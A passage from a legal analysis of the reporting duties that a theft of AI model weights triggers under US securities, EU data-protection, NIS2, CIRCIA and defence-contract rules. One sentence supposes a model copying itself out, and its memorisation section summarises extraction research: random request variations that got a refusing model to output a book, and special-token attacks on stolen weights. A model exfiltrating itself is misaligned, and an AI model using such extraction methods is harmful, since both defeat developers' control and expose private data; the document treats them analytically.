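Asking for a delay does not extend the deadline. According to BCLP's *SEC Staff Publishes New Guidance for Handling Cybersecurity Incidents*, the Attorney General must make the determination and notify the SEC before the filing is due. If the Attorney General refuses or does not respond in time, the company must still file by the deadline. With only four business days, a developer would need to approach the FBI, which receives the requests, before it had finished judging materiality. The Justice Department had approved delays before F5's. Cooley's *Cybersecurity Form 8-Ks* describes an earlier filing that the department allowed a company to postpone twice. SEC staff did not question those delays but asked the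 company to clarify whether the incident was material.

Whether stolen weights qualify for a delay depends on the danger of disclosing the theft, not the danger of the theft itself. An announcement could reveal to other attackers that a certain kind of storage is vulnerable, or alert the thief while investigators are still watching. Both are good reasons for a short delay. Once the developer has closed the hole and the thief knows of the discovery, the reason for secrecy is less clear, even if the model could help someone build a weapon, and a warning might help potential victims more than silence would.

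A useful side effect of the delay is that a company requesting one must tell the federal government about the theft within days of finding it material, in enough detail to justify the request. No American AI statute now in force requires this for a theft that has hurt nobody. But the request is voluntary, and a company would make it only if it otherwise had to tell the public.

### The campaign to repeal the rule

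Item 1.05 was still in force in December 2026, although five banking and securities trade groups, including the American Bankers Association and the Bank Policy Institute, petitioned the SEC to rescind it on May 22, 2025. They argued that public disclosure undercuts the confidential reports that banks already make to their regulators, that the national-security delay is too narrow and complicated to help, and that criminals use the rule for extortion. The extortion complaint has some basis. In November 2023 a ransomware gang reported one of its victims, the software company MeridianLink, to the SEC for not disclosing the gang's attack, although the rule had not yet taken effect. Someone who stole a developer's weights could threaten to do the same.

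On April 10, 2026, the groups again asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, arguing that Item 8.01, periodic reports and the general materiality rules already cover the subject. Their letter was published as *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) by SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association. It also calls the definition of "cybersecurity incident" too broad and proposes largely aligning it with the rule under which banks notify their regulators.

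That proposal could take most thefts of weights out of the rule even if Item 1.05 survived. The banking rule requires notice when an incident has materially disrupted or degraded a bank's operations or business lines, or is reasonably likely to. That definition suits a failed payment system, but copying a model doesn't disrupt any service. To bring the theft under the definition, a developer would have to read "degraded" broadly enough to cover a business line that still works but whose model is no longer secret.

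The SEC has also become less willing to bring enforcement cases. In October 2023 it sued SolarWinds and its head of information security for allegedly misleading investors about the company's defences before and after the Russian attack. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case, including the claims about how SolarWinds had announced the attack, which the judge found relied on hindsight and speculation. The SEC dropped the rest on November 20, 2025. The events predate Item 1.05, so the outcome does not change that rule. But a developer deciding whether a theft is material will notice that the SEC dropped its best-known cybersecurity disclosure case and does not appear to have brought any public case for a breach of Item 1.05.

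The SEC does not seem to have proposed a change to Item 1.05 so far. In January 2026 its chair, Paul Atkins, opened a review of Regulation S-K, the main body of disclosure rules. The aim is to draw out material information and "avoid compelling the disclosure of immaterial information" (Atkins, *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, 2026). In May the SEC proposed to simplify share registration and the categories of reporting company, and in November it proposed to cut back reporting on executives' pay. The November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (SEC, 2026), does not include Item 106, which defines a cybersecurity incident, in its list of Regulation S-K items to amend. The review is still open, and the trade groups' request fits its stated aim.

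Even after repeal, listed developers could not hide a material theft indefinitely. Their quarterly and annual reports would still have to avoid misleading investors, and Nasdaq requires its listed companies to disclose material news promptly except in unusual circumstances. But Nasdaq's rule sets no fixed deadline and does not specify what a disclosure must contain, and a quarterly report can come months after the theft.

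## Is a theft of weights a breach of personal data?

A theft of weights is often a breach of personal data, but usually because the thief took other data as well. An intruder who reaches a developer's models may also copy customers' chats, training examples or employees' passwords, and both European and American law have settled rules for those. European regulators disagree about whether the weights themselves contain personal data, and American courts have barely considered the question. Data-protection law covers private companies such as OpenAI as well as listed ones, and it applies even if nobody has suffered an injury. But its purpose is to protect the people whose data a company holds, so a developer could comply fully by reporting the stolen chats while saying very little about the stolen model.

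The main European law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A personal data breach is a security failure that leads to the loss, alteration or disclosure of such data, or to unauthorised access to it. Most of the duties fall on the "controller", the company that decides why and how to use the data. They also bind American developers that offer services to people in the EU. Unlike the AI Act's reporting duty, they can apply even if the model has never been on the market.

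### Other data taken in the same intrusion

Stolen chat logs are personal data on any view, and often sensitive, because people tell chatbots about their health, marriages and legal troubles, usually from accounts that carry a name or email address. Fine-tuning sets vary more, from solved maths problems that may contain no personal data to hospital sets that may consist of patients' letters.

After the Fireworks AI intrusions, Notion could write to its customers about the affected data without first settling whether any model file was legally personal data.

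Thieves often get in with an employee's login, and the employee's name and working password are personal data. The theft of even one login is therefore a personal data breach, but if the company resets the password within the hour, the risk to the employee may be too low to require a report. The risk would be much greater if the thieves copied a staff directory with home addresses and passport scans.

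A developer can usually tell from its access records which of these files an intruder opened. But careful developers keep weights and customer data on separate machines, so a thief who breaks into the machines holding the weights may take nothing else. Good security therefore makes it more likely that the duty to notify depends entirely on whether the weights themselves contain personal data.

### Do weights contain personal data?

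In July 2024 the data-protection authority of Hamburg, a German city-state, took the position that large language models store no personal data. Its discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024), is not legally binding. The paper's first thesis, as summarised by poklaszlo (2024) in *Do large language models store personal data?*, is that merely storing a language model is therefore not processing under the GDPR.

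The authority reasoned that training turns the relationships between tokens, many of them only fragments of words, into numbers, and that the resulting model "lacks the necessary direct, targeted association to individuals" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax, *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*, 2024). A chatbot may still produce personal data, and the GDPR applies to that output. But on this view, someone who copies only the weights has not taken personal data.

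*Machine Learners Should Acknowledge the Legal Implications of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Denmark's authority agrees with Hamburg's, but argues against their view. It says a model could itself be personal data if it has memorised training text, meaning that it retains the text closely enough for someone to extract it. This applies even if the text came from the public internet, because personal data keeps its legal status after publication.

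A compressed customer list also contains no readable names, yet nobody doubts that it is personal data. Defenders of Hamburg's position can reply that a compressed file always unpacks into exactly what went in, while a model produces likely text and mixes true statements with invented ones. That distinction is fair for most of what a model learned, but not for passages it recites word for word.

The Hamburg view also has a practical advantage, though this is only a weak reason to think it correct. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* explains that under the opposing view, a company that wants to use a language model must first check whether anyone could extract personal data from it and, if so, whether its training complied with the GDPR. Few companies that buy a model could do these checks.

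The European Data Protection Board, in which the EU's national authorities sit, gave a different answer in December 2024. In Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB (2024) declined to treat all models alike. National authorities should examine each claim that a model is anonymous, and the claim succeeds only if two things are both "insignificant":

1. the likelihood that someone could extract, directly or by calculating probabilities, personal data about the people whose data went into training;
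2. the likelihood that someone could obtain such data from the model's answers, intentionally or not.

The authority must take into account all the means that the developer or another person is reasonably likely to use. *EDPB Opinion 28/2024*, a summary by the law firm CMS, adds that the assessment should allow for unintended reuse or disclosure of the model. Theft is an unintended disclosure that a frontier developer can foresee. The developer therefore has to consider what a skilled person could do with the stolen weights, and cannot rely only on the filters and usage limits on its own service.

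The Swiss law firm VISCHER takes a position between the two. Its *Language models with and without personal data* treats the prompt as the means of identification, and says that whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that prompt depends on the application. This test works well for a company that runs a model for one known purpose, but it is hard to apply after a theft, because the developer does not know on the first day whether the thief wants a cheap programming assistant or plans to search the model for secrets.

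Later decisions have mostly moved away from Hamburg's general answer. In July 2025, France's data-protection authority, the CNIL, published guidance on how to analyse a model's status. The guidance starts from the premise that the GDPR applies to many models trained on personal data, and it treats robust filters as one way to prevent a system from processing such data. But these filters normally run as separate software, so a thief can copy the weights without them.

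In *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that data without names can be personal data for a company able to link it to people, but not for a recipient who lacks any reasonable means of doing so. A developer could therefore argue that it cannot identify anyone from the weights, but this argument would be weak if the developer had run extraction tests and found people's details.

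Courts have also considered, in copyright cases, whether models store the works they were trained on. On November 11, 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained memorised copies of song lyrics. A week earlier, the High Court in London had held that Stability AI's image model did not store copies of the photographs it was trained on. The results differ partly because the Munich court had proof that simple prompts made the models reproduce the lyrics. No court in the EU appears to have ruled directly on whether weights are personal data.

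Without a ruling, the Board's test is the best guide, because the authorities that would receive a notification helped write it. Under that test, a stolen model's legal status depends on what personal data people can extract from it.

### How much text can people extract?

Researchers usually measure memorisation by giving a model the start of a passage from its training text and checking whether it supplies the rest. A model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so the chance that it will produce a given 50-token passage is the product of 50 probabilities:

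*P*(passage) = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

If the model gives each correct token a probability of 98.6 percent, it will reproduce the passage about half the time. At 90 percent per token, it will do so about once in 200 attempts.

*On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction* (2025) explains that earlier work established that memorisation rises with the size of the model, the number of times a passage appears in training, and the length of the opening that the researcher supplies. All three matter for a frontier model, which is very large and whose training data repeats popular texts many times.

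In *Extracting Memorized Pieces of (Copyrighted) Books from Open-Weight Language Models*, Cooper and colleagues (2025) applied the probability method to models whose weights anyone can download. They gave each model 50 tokens of a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had at least a 50 percent chance of reproducing the next 50 tokens for about 42 percent of the first Harry Potter book. Even the largest models had memorised little of most books. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that analyses of this kind have made it possible to reconstruct some books almost completely.

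Commercial models also reproduce text from their training data, although their developers train them not to. In *Extracting Books from Production Language Models*, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) asked four hosted models to continue the opening of a book, then repeatedly asked for more. They recovered 76.8 percent of the first Harry Potter book nearly word for word from Gemini 2.5 Pro and 70.3 percent from Grok 3, without needing to bypass any safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused at first, but produced 95.8 percent of the book after the researchers tried many random variations of the request. GPT-4.1 stopped after about 4 percent. Newer models have since replaced all four, and their developers may have reduced the problem.

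Whether a model has memorised a novel that appears on thousands of websites is poor evidence of whether it has memorised a private person's address. The best-known measurement for personal details dates from 2023, when Nasr and colleagues found that if they told ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, it eventually stopped and produced text from its training data. About 17 percent of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal details, such as phone numbers and email addresses. OpenAI has since blocked that method, and nobody outside the laboratories seems to have published a comparable rate for the frontier models of late 2026.

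A model can memorise only a limited amount. Morris and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Do Language Models Memorize?*, trained hundreds of small models and estimated that each weight can hold about 3.6 bits of memorised data. If that figure held for a model with a trillion weights, the model could memorise about 450 gigabytes, which is less than 1 percent of a training set of fifteen trillion tokens (roughly 60 terabytes). This helps developers, since details about most people in the training text would not be recoverable. But 450 gigabytes of text could still include details about very many people.

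### What the weights add

Someone who can only query a hosted model sees only what the developer chooses to return. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a paper on measuring extraction risk, notes that OpenAI does not give GPT-5 users token probabilities and that Anthropic's interfaces do not provide them either. Anyone who has the weights can calculate all of these probabilities.

Suppose a thief knows a person's name and all but the last four digits of their identity number. With the weights, the thief can calculate the probability the model assigns to each of the 10,000 possible endings and see whether any stands out. A thief who could only query a hosted model would have to ask repeatedly and count the answers, while the developer watched for such behaviour.

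A thief can also control the special tokens that hosted services use to mark where a user's turn begins and ends. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes an attack that begins a prompt with these tokens, which leads the model to recite examples from the later stages of its training. The attack works only on models with open weights, because closed services do not let customers alter the tokens. A thief who takes a closed model's weights is no longer bound by that restriction.

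The same paper found that checking for exact matches misses at least nine-tenths of the extracted training data that comparing meaning would detect. This result is more worrying for privacy than one about novels, because the later stages of training may use conversations written by contractors or customers. However, the study covered training examples in general and did not count how many identified a person.

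The holder of a copy can also train it to stop refusing requests and keep testing it for years. A model behind its developer's safeguards might therefore pass the second part of the Board's test, on answers to queries, but fail the first, on extraction. Given the experiments, I expect few of the largest models to pass both, but an unusually careful developer might manage it by removing personal details and repeated passages before training.

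### The 72-hour deadline

Under Article 33 of the GDPR, a controller has 72 hours to notify its data-protection authority after becoming "aware" of a personal data breach. If it takes longer, it must explain the delay. A developer with its European headquarters in Ireland would normally notify the Irish authority, which then deals with the other member states' authorities. A developer with no establishment in the EU may have to notify the authority of every member state where affected people live.

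The Board's 2023 guidelines on breach notification treat a controller as aware once it has a reasonable degree of certainty that a security incident has compromised personal data. They allow a short investigation first, so the 72 hours would start when the controller has, for example, proof that the intruder copied a folder of chat logs, rather than when it receives an alert about a strange login.

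A developer may know exactly which weights the thief copied and still be unsure whether they count as personal data. That uncertainty probably does not postpone the deadline, because it concerns the law and the model rather than the incident. The Board expects a developer that calls its model anonymous to have documents supporting the claim, so the developer should have answered the question before any theft. A developer that starts its first extraction tests after the theft would have trouble explaining why it needed the extra time.

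The notice must describe the breach, its likely consequences and the developer's response, and give a contact. It must also give the approximate number of people and records affected, but only "where possible". The developer can supply information in stages, so a notice sent within three days could be valid without giving any numbers.

A controller need not notify the authority if the breach is "unlikely to result in a risk" to people. This exception is probably a developer's best argument when a thief has taken only weights. Models memorise mostly text that appears many times in their training data. Personal data repeated that often, such as a politician's birthday, is usually public already, so a thief could find it without the model.

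The argument is weaker in three cases. Some web pages were public when the developer collected them but were later removed, perhaps at the person's request. Some training text came from private sources, such as users' conversations. And a model can bring together facts about one person that were previously scattered. A developer that trained on its users' chats would find it hard to argue that a risk is unlikely without good test results, while one that used only filtered public text has a reasonable case for not notifying. In both situations, the developer must keep an internal record of any personal data breach, which the authority can inspect.

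Encryption can remove the need to notify, but only in some thefts. Under the Board's guidelines, the loss of properly encrypted data is unlikely to put people at risk if the key is safe and the controller has a usable copy. The theft of an encrypted backup drive might therefore not require notification. But a model has to be decrypted before it can run, and an intruder using an engineer's account may receive the decrypted file automatically. If the thief also took the keys, encryption makes no difference. If the keys leak later, the developer has to assess the risk again and may have to notify.

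The maximum fine for breaking these rules is €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €400 million. Actual fines for late notification have been far smaller. For example, the Dutch data protection authority fined Booking.com €475,000 for reporting a breach 22 days late.

### How to tell people nobody can identify

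Article 34 requires the controller to tell the affected people without undue delay if the breach is likely to result in a *high* risk to them. If chat logs are stolen, the developer can write to the account holders, but if only the weights are stolen, it has no list of the people whose data someone could extract. It cannot produce a complete list either, because a failed attempt to extract someone's address doesn't rule out that another method would work.

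The list of names would also change from one version of a model to the next. Borkar and colleagues (2025) found in *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* that adding some people's details to the training text could make a model memorise more of other people's details, about 7.5 times as many in one setting. Removing one person's details could also cause the model to memorise another's. A developer that tested its released model could not assume that a stolen checkpoint would reveal the same names.

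Under the GDPR, if contacting people individually would take disproportionate effort, the controller must instead make a public announcement or do something equally effective. A developer could publish a notice that names the copied model, describes the sources of its training text and explains what a thief might extract. This is the only European data-protection duty that could force a company to tell the public about a theft of weights, and it applies only when the risk to people is high.

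A developer could notify some groups directly instead of relying on a general announcement. It knows which users' conversations it trained on, has contact details for the contractors who wrote examples, and knows who has asked it to delete or suppress information about them. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely said went to prison for bribery. If a filter outside the model is the only protection for such people, anyone with a stolen copy could run the model without it.

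For everyone else, the developer could offer to test its own copy of the model on request. Someone would submit a name and perhaps a phone number, and the developer would report whether the model could complete the details. The service would have to collect personal data to work, and a negative result would not prove much. People whose data did appear could do little beyond changing a phone number or watching for fraud, since they cannot make the thief delete anything.

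High risk is therefore hard to establish for weights alone, because it requires some evidence that the model reveals harmful details about private people, such as medical histories or passwords. If the authority disagrees with the controller's assessment, it can order the controller to tell the people affected, but only if it knows about the theft.

### When the stolen model belongs to a customer

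Many businesses pay a developer or hosting company to fine-tune a model on the business's data. The business is usually the controller of that data, and the company that trains or stores the model is a "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. Article 33(2) requires a processor to tell the controller about a personal data breach "without undue delay" after becoming aware of it. The article sets no deadline in hours, though contracts often do. The processor must report even low-risk breaches, because assessing the risk is the controller's job.

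If someone stole a model that a hospital had fine-tuned on patients' letters, the host would have to tell the hospital, and the hospital would decide whether to notify the authority and the patients. According to the Board's guidelines, the hospital's 72 hours start when the host informs it. The hospital could still be fined if the host was slow to do so. In 2020 Ireland's authority fined Twitter's Irish company €450,000 after its American parent, acting as processor, was slow to tell it about a bug. The authority held that the Irish company should have known sooner.

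Fine-tuned weights are more likely than general ones to count as personal data. Fine-tuning often repeats a small set of examples several times, which encourages memorisation, and the examples may come from confidential records. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patient letters also knows whose letters it used, so it can notify those patients without working out which letters the model memorised. The theft of a small customer's fine-tuned model may therefore be easier to deal with, both legally and practically, than the theft of the frontier model it was built on.

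A processor must notify a customer only about breaches of personal data that it handles for that customer. If a thief takes the developer's general model and no customer data, the GDPR gives the developer's business customers no right to be told about the theft.

### The proposal to narrow the duty

The European Commission has proposed giving companies more time to report data breaches and dropping the duty to report many of them. The proposal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the GDPR and other digital laws that went to the Council of the EU in November 2025. The AI part of the package has since become law, but the part on data breaches has not.

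The Council of the EU's June draft *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026) accepts both of the main changes the Commission proposed to Article 33. The deadline for notifying the authority would become 96 hours, and a controller would have to notify it only if the breach was likely to result in a high risk, the standard that now applies to telling individuals.

| Likely risk to people | Present rule | Proposed rule |
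|---|---|---|
| Risk unlikely | Internal record only | Internal record only |
| Some risk, but not high | Notify the authority within 72 hours | Internal record only |
| High risk | Notify the authority within 72 hours and the people without undue delay | Notify the authority within 96 hours and the people without undue delay |

The higher threshold matters much more than the extra day. A theft of weights alone will usually belong in the middle row, because someone could probably extract personal data from them, but nobody can show serious harm to particular people. Under the proposal, the developer would record such a theft in its own files without notifying anyone. Thefts of chat logs would mostly stay in the bottom row.

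The draft would also have the Board draw up and publish lists of circumstances that are and are not likely to create a high risk. If one of those lists mentioned stolen AI models, it could settle whether such a theft is likely to create a high risk.

The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that member states agreed their position on October 21, 2026. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) confirms that the agreed text keeps the 96-hour deadline. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), companies would report through a national entry point in each member state instead of the single European one that the Commission wanted.

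The Council also rejected the Commission's proposal that information should not count as personal data for a company that cannot itself identify the person, even if a later recipient could. The member states kept the existing definition, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The change would have helped developers, who might have argued that they could not identify anyone from their weights, so the weights were not personal data in their hands, whatever a thief could do with them.

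The Commission's proposal is in tension with Hamburg's position. One article, on the use of personal data to develop AI, called for safeguards for "residually retained data in the AI system or AI model". This implies that a model can retain personal data, but not how often that happens.

None of this is law yet, so the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold still apply. Parliament decides on an equal footing with the Council, as the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework* sets out, and it has not agreed its position. Two of its committees published a joint draft in June, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). By early December, a dispute within Parliament's largest group, the centre-right EPP, had paused the talks there, according to *Digital Omnibus* by Svenskt Näringsliv, a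 Swedish business federation. EU leaders had asked for a deal before the end of 2026.

### Breach laws in California and New York

American states' breach laws are narrower, covering only listed items of personal information that a criminal could misuse. In both California and New York, the list includes a name together with a Social Security number, a driver's licence number, certain financial account details, biometric data, or medical or health-insurance information. It also includes a username or email address together with a password that opens an online account.

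These lists cover much of what a thief might take alongside the weights. A named user's chat about a diagnosis may count as medical information, and staff logins as account credentials. The theft of a database of names and email addresses, without passwords, would be a personal data breach in Europe but would not require a notice in either state.

The deadlines are longer than Europe's. Since January 1, 2026, California has required businesses to notify affected residents within 30 calendar days of discovering the breach, with extra time allowed if the police need it or if the business is still determining the scope of the breach and restoring its systems. If more than 500 residents are affected, the business must also send the state attorney general a sample of the notice within 15 days of notifying the residents. New York also allows 30 days from discovery, with extra time if the police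 need it, but since December 2024 it has not allowed extra time to determine the scope. Businesses there must also notify the attorney general, the Department of State and the state police.

New York's law covers unauthorised access to the data, while California's applies only if someone acquired it. If an intruder opened a file of customers' identity numbers without copying it, the company could therefore have a duty to give notice in New York but arguably not in California. In both states, a company that stores data for someone else must tell the owner about a breach immediately.

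Both laws apply to "computerized data" that includes the listed items, and neither defines the phrase. A weight file is certainly computerized data, but it is harder to say whether it includes anyone's Social Security number. Nobody can identify which weights hold the number, and those same weights also help the model write poetry and code. The legislators were plainly thinking of records, such as rows in a database.

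However, neither law requires a person to be able to read the data directly. If a model reliably responds to a person's name with that person's real Social Security number, a thief with the file and ordinary software can get the number as easily as from a stolen database. The developer could not call the number encrypted merely because it is unreadable in the file. California's law treats data as encrypted only if a generally accepted security method made it unreadable, and training a model is not such a method.

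Since January 2025, the California Consumer Privacy Act has provided that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems capable of outputting it. That definition governs consumers' privacy rights. California's breach law has its own definition, which doesn't include those words. A court could treat the newer wording as a sign of how California understands such data, or could infer that the legislature chose not to extend the breach law. No court appears to have decided the point.

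Even on the broader reading, the developer would need reason to believe that its model contained a listed item about an identifiable resident. Developers commonly filter identity and card numbers out of training text, and a number that the filter missed once is unlikely to be memorised. If the model had never produced a real number in the developer's tests, the developer could reasonably conclude that it had no duty to notify anyone. If the model had produced some, the developer could use those results to identify at least some of the people it had to notify.

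## What other reporting rules and contracts can apply?

Several rules outside AI, securities and data-protection law can require a developer to report a theft of weights before anyone has been hurt. The two that matter most today are the EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, which applies if the developer counts as a cloud provider, and a US defence contract clause, which applies if the thief reached a system that holds certain military information. A US act on critical infrastructure would probably cover every large developer, but companies do not yet have to report under it. Contracts with cloud hosts, customers and insurers can also require notices, most of them private.

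### The American critical-infrastructure act

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022, but the act depends on a regulation that the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has not yet brought into force. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final version. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA sent the final version to the White House on October 1, 2026, and that the review was still pending on November 10. For now, only federal civilian agencies must report incidents to CISA.

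CISA's proposal, *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), is the best guide to the final rule, although many commenters asked for a narrower scope. It would cover a company in a critical infrastructure sector, such as information technology, if the company either exceeds the federal small-business size limit for its industry or meets one of a list of criteria. The criteria do not mention AI developers or data centres, but frontier developers and large data-centre operators far exceed the size limit, which for software companies is some tens of millions of dollars in annual revenue. Many developers would also meet one of the criteria because they knowingly sell information technology to the federal government. A developer that sells software to millions of people would struggle to argue that it is a research laboratory outside the information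 technology sector.

A covered company would have to report a "substantial cyber incident". Two parts of the definition could fit stolen weights:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality of the company's information system or network;
- unauthorised access to the system, or to any non-public information in it, through a compromised cloud provider, another outside data host or a supplier.

A theft through a compromised cloud host would clearly qualify, because the second part sets no minimum for how much the intruder saw. If a thief broke into the developer's own servers, the loss of confidentiality would have to be "substantial", and the developer could hardly call the theft of its best model minor. It could point out that the phrase refers to the confidentiality of a system, not a file, but the file is the main thing the system exists to protect.

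The first part applies whatever the cause, so it probably covers a dishonest employee or a model that copies itself out. The proposal excludes break-ins done in good faith at the owner's request, such as security tests.

The report would be due 72 hours after the company reasonably believes the incident occurred. If the thief used a digital attack to extort money and the company paid, the company would also have to report the payment within 24 hours. This requirement might cover a payment to stop a thief from publishing the weights.

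CISA would receive far more information than a state office does under the three AI laws. The report must cover the affected systems and their locations, the kinds of information taken, the weakness the intruder exploited, the company's defences and any known effect on national security. The company would then have to send updates until it told CISA that it had "fully mitigated and resolved" the incident. That standard fits weight theft poorly, because nobody can recall the stolen file.

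The proposal has no fine for failing to report. CISA could ask the company for information, issue a subpoena, go to court to enforce it, and refer the company to officials who can bar it from federal contracts. Being barred could cost a developer with large government sales more than California's maximum penalty of $1 million.

### Defence contracts

Defence contractors must already report certain cyber incidents to the Department of Defense within 72 hours of discovering them, under a standard contract clause, *252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024). The department reorganised its contracting rules in 2026, but JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’* lists this clause among the parts that stayed the same.

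The duty arises when an incident affects "covered defense information" or a contractor's unclassified system that holds it. Covered defense information is sensitive but unclassified, and includes technical information with a military or space application whose release the government restricts. Information qualifies only if the department supplied it and identified it in the contract, or if the contractor developed, received, used or stored it in support of the contract.

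The weights of an ordinary commercial model are not covered information merely because soldiers use the model, since the government does not restrict their release and the developer made them for the general market. The weights would probably be covered if the developer fine-tuned a version on restricted weapons data or built one to recognise military targets. The clause's examples of technical information include data sets and computer software, so a file of weights fits that category fairly well.

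A theft of ordinary weights can also be reportable because of where the developer kept them. If the weights were on a system that also held covered defense information, the contractor must report the theft because it affected that system, even if the thief ignored the military files. A developer that does its military work on separate machines would avoid this duty.

A contractor that can show access but not copying must still report, because the clause's definition of "compromise" includes a violation of a system's security policy in which someone "may have" copied information to unauthorised media. But a cyber incident must involve "the use of computer networks", so the definition might not cover an employee who copied the weights to a drive plugged directly into a server and carried the drive out.

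After the report, the contractor must preserve images of the affected systems for at least 90 days and give the department access for forensic analysis if it asks. The department may share what it learns with organisations whose missions the information may affect, or that can help detect similar incidents. It could perhaps warn another developer with the same weakness this way, but the clause does not require it to.

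The clause also requires a contractor that stores covered information with an outside cloud provider to ensure that the provider follows the same reporting rules. Subcontractors that handle covered information must report to the department themselves and give the report number to the contractor above them.

Two kinds of agreement can fall outside the rule. According to ND-ISAC's *DFARS Clause 252.204-7012 Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*, contracts solely for commercial off-the-shelf items do not include the clause. A developer might describe an unmodified model as such an item. The department also buys prototypes through "other transaction" agreements, to which ordinary procurement clauses do not automatically apply. OpenAI's $200 million defence award of June 2025 was one such agreement. The parties can write an equivalent duty into these agreements,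 but outsiders usually cannot tell whether they have.

### Security clearances and civilian contracts

Under the National Industrial Security Program rules, companies cleared to handle classified information must report its loss or suspected compromise to the agency that oversees their clearance. The rules also require cleared defence contractors to report cyber incidents on classified systems immediately. These duties would cover weights that the government had classified or that were taken from a classified network.

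Another of these rules could cover a theft of purely commercial weights. A cleared company must promptly report to the FBI any "actual, probable or possible espionage" at any of its locations. If a cleared developer had good reason to suspect that a foreign intelligence service had stolen its flagship model, it would probably have to tell the FBI, even if the thief had touched nothing classified. Espionage traditionally means spying on government secrets, so the developer could argue that the rule does not apply, but American law also has a crime of economic espionage, which is stealing trade secrets to benefit a foreign government. A theft by ordinary criminals would not trigger this duty.

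Employees with security clearances must report certain foreign contacts and some worrying conduct by cleared colleagues. Such a report might expose an insider before or after a theft, but these employees have no general duty to report the theft of commercial weights.

A federal proposal of June 2026 would also require civilian contractors to report unauthorised access to "controlled unclassified information" within 72 hours of discovery (Starks, 2026, *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish line*). An earlier draft allowed eight hours and included suspected incidents. In October 2026, procurement lawyers thought the final rule could arrive by the end of the year. Like the defence clause, the rule would depend on what government information the thief reached, so it would seldom cover the theft of a general-purpose model.

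The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the federal government, has proposed a contract clause on large language models that protects the government's data, not the models themselves. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) describes a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents that affect the handling of government data, followed by daily updates. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, that data consists of what the government submits to the model and what the model produces under the contract. A theft of the weights alone would therefore not clearly trigger the clause. If a theft also exposed government data, the duty could bind even a developer that had never dealt with the government, because the requirements pass down the whole supply chain (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026).

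### Europe's NIS2 Directive

NIS2 is the EU's main law on the cybersecurity of important services, and member states apply it through national legislation. It covers medium-sized and large providers of cloud computing and data-centre services, among many others. After becoming aware of a "significant" incident, a provider must send:

1. an early warning within 24 hours;
2. a fuller notification within 72 hours;
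3. a final report within one month of that notification.

The reports go to a national cybersecurity response team or regulator, not to the AI Office. For the largest providers, the maximum fine under national law must be at least €10 million or 2 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A separate EU regulation of October 2024 defines a "significant" incident for cloud providers, data centres and several other digital businesses. One of its tests is whether the incident has caused or could cause the exfiltration of the provider's own trade secrets. Under EU law, a trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. The weights of a closed frontier model easily fit this definition. The test doesn't require injury, interruption of service or the involvement of personal data, so this binding rule comes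 closer than the text of the AI Act to covering a simple theft of weights.

It is unclear whether an AI developer is a cloud provider under NIS2. The directive defines a cloud computing service as one that lets customers administer on demand, and access remotely, a flexible pool of shared computing resources. A developer that sells access to its models over the internet arguably does this, since its customers share chips and use more or fewer as needed. The directive's recitals also treat software offered as an online service as cloud computing.

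The developer could answer that its customers buy text, not computing resources, and don't administer anything. The directive also lists search engines and online marketplaces separately, which would have little point if every online service that runs on shared servers were a cloud service. The developer's argument is reasonable for a simple chatbot but weaker for a platform on which businesses fine-tune models, store files and reserve computing capacity.

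Google, Microsoft and Amazon are certainly cloud providers, but the trade secret must also belong to the "relevant entity". They could raise the technical objection that it does not, because in a large group one company may run the European cloud service while another owns the model.

If a thief takes a developer's weights from a host, the trade secret belongs to the developer, not the host. The host would still have to report the theft, because another test covers malicious incidents that compromise the confidentiality of data connected with its cloud service. However, NIS2 requires a provider to tell its customers about an incident only where appropriate, and when the incident is likely to affect the service they receive. Secretly copying the weights doesn't disrupt the service, so the regulator could learn of the theft from the host while the developer had no right under NIS2 to be told.

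Since September 11, 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has also required makers of connected products to report flaws that attackers are exploiting and severe incidents that affect a product's security. *How CISOs Should Navigate a Growing UK-EU Cyber Compliance Squeeze* (Flack, 2026) treats these duties as part of a growing overlap between EU and British rules. They would rarely apply to stolen weights, because copying the model behind a chatbot app does not make a customer's copy of the app less secure.

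### Britain's unfinished bill

Britain's current rules would rarely require a report of stolen model weights. Regulations from 2018 require cloud providers to report an incident within 72 hours if it substantially affects the *provision* of their service, and copying a file does not.

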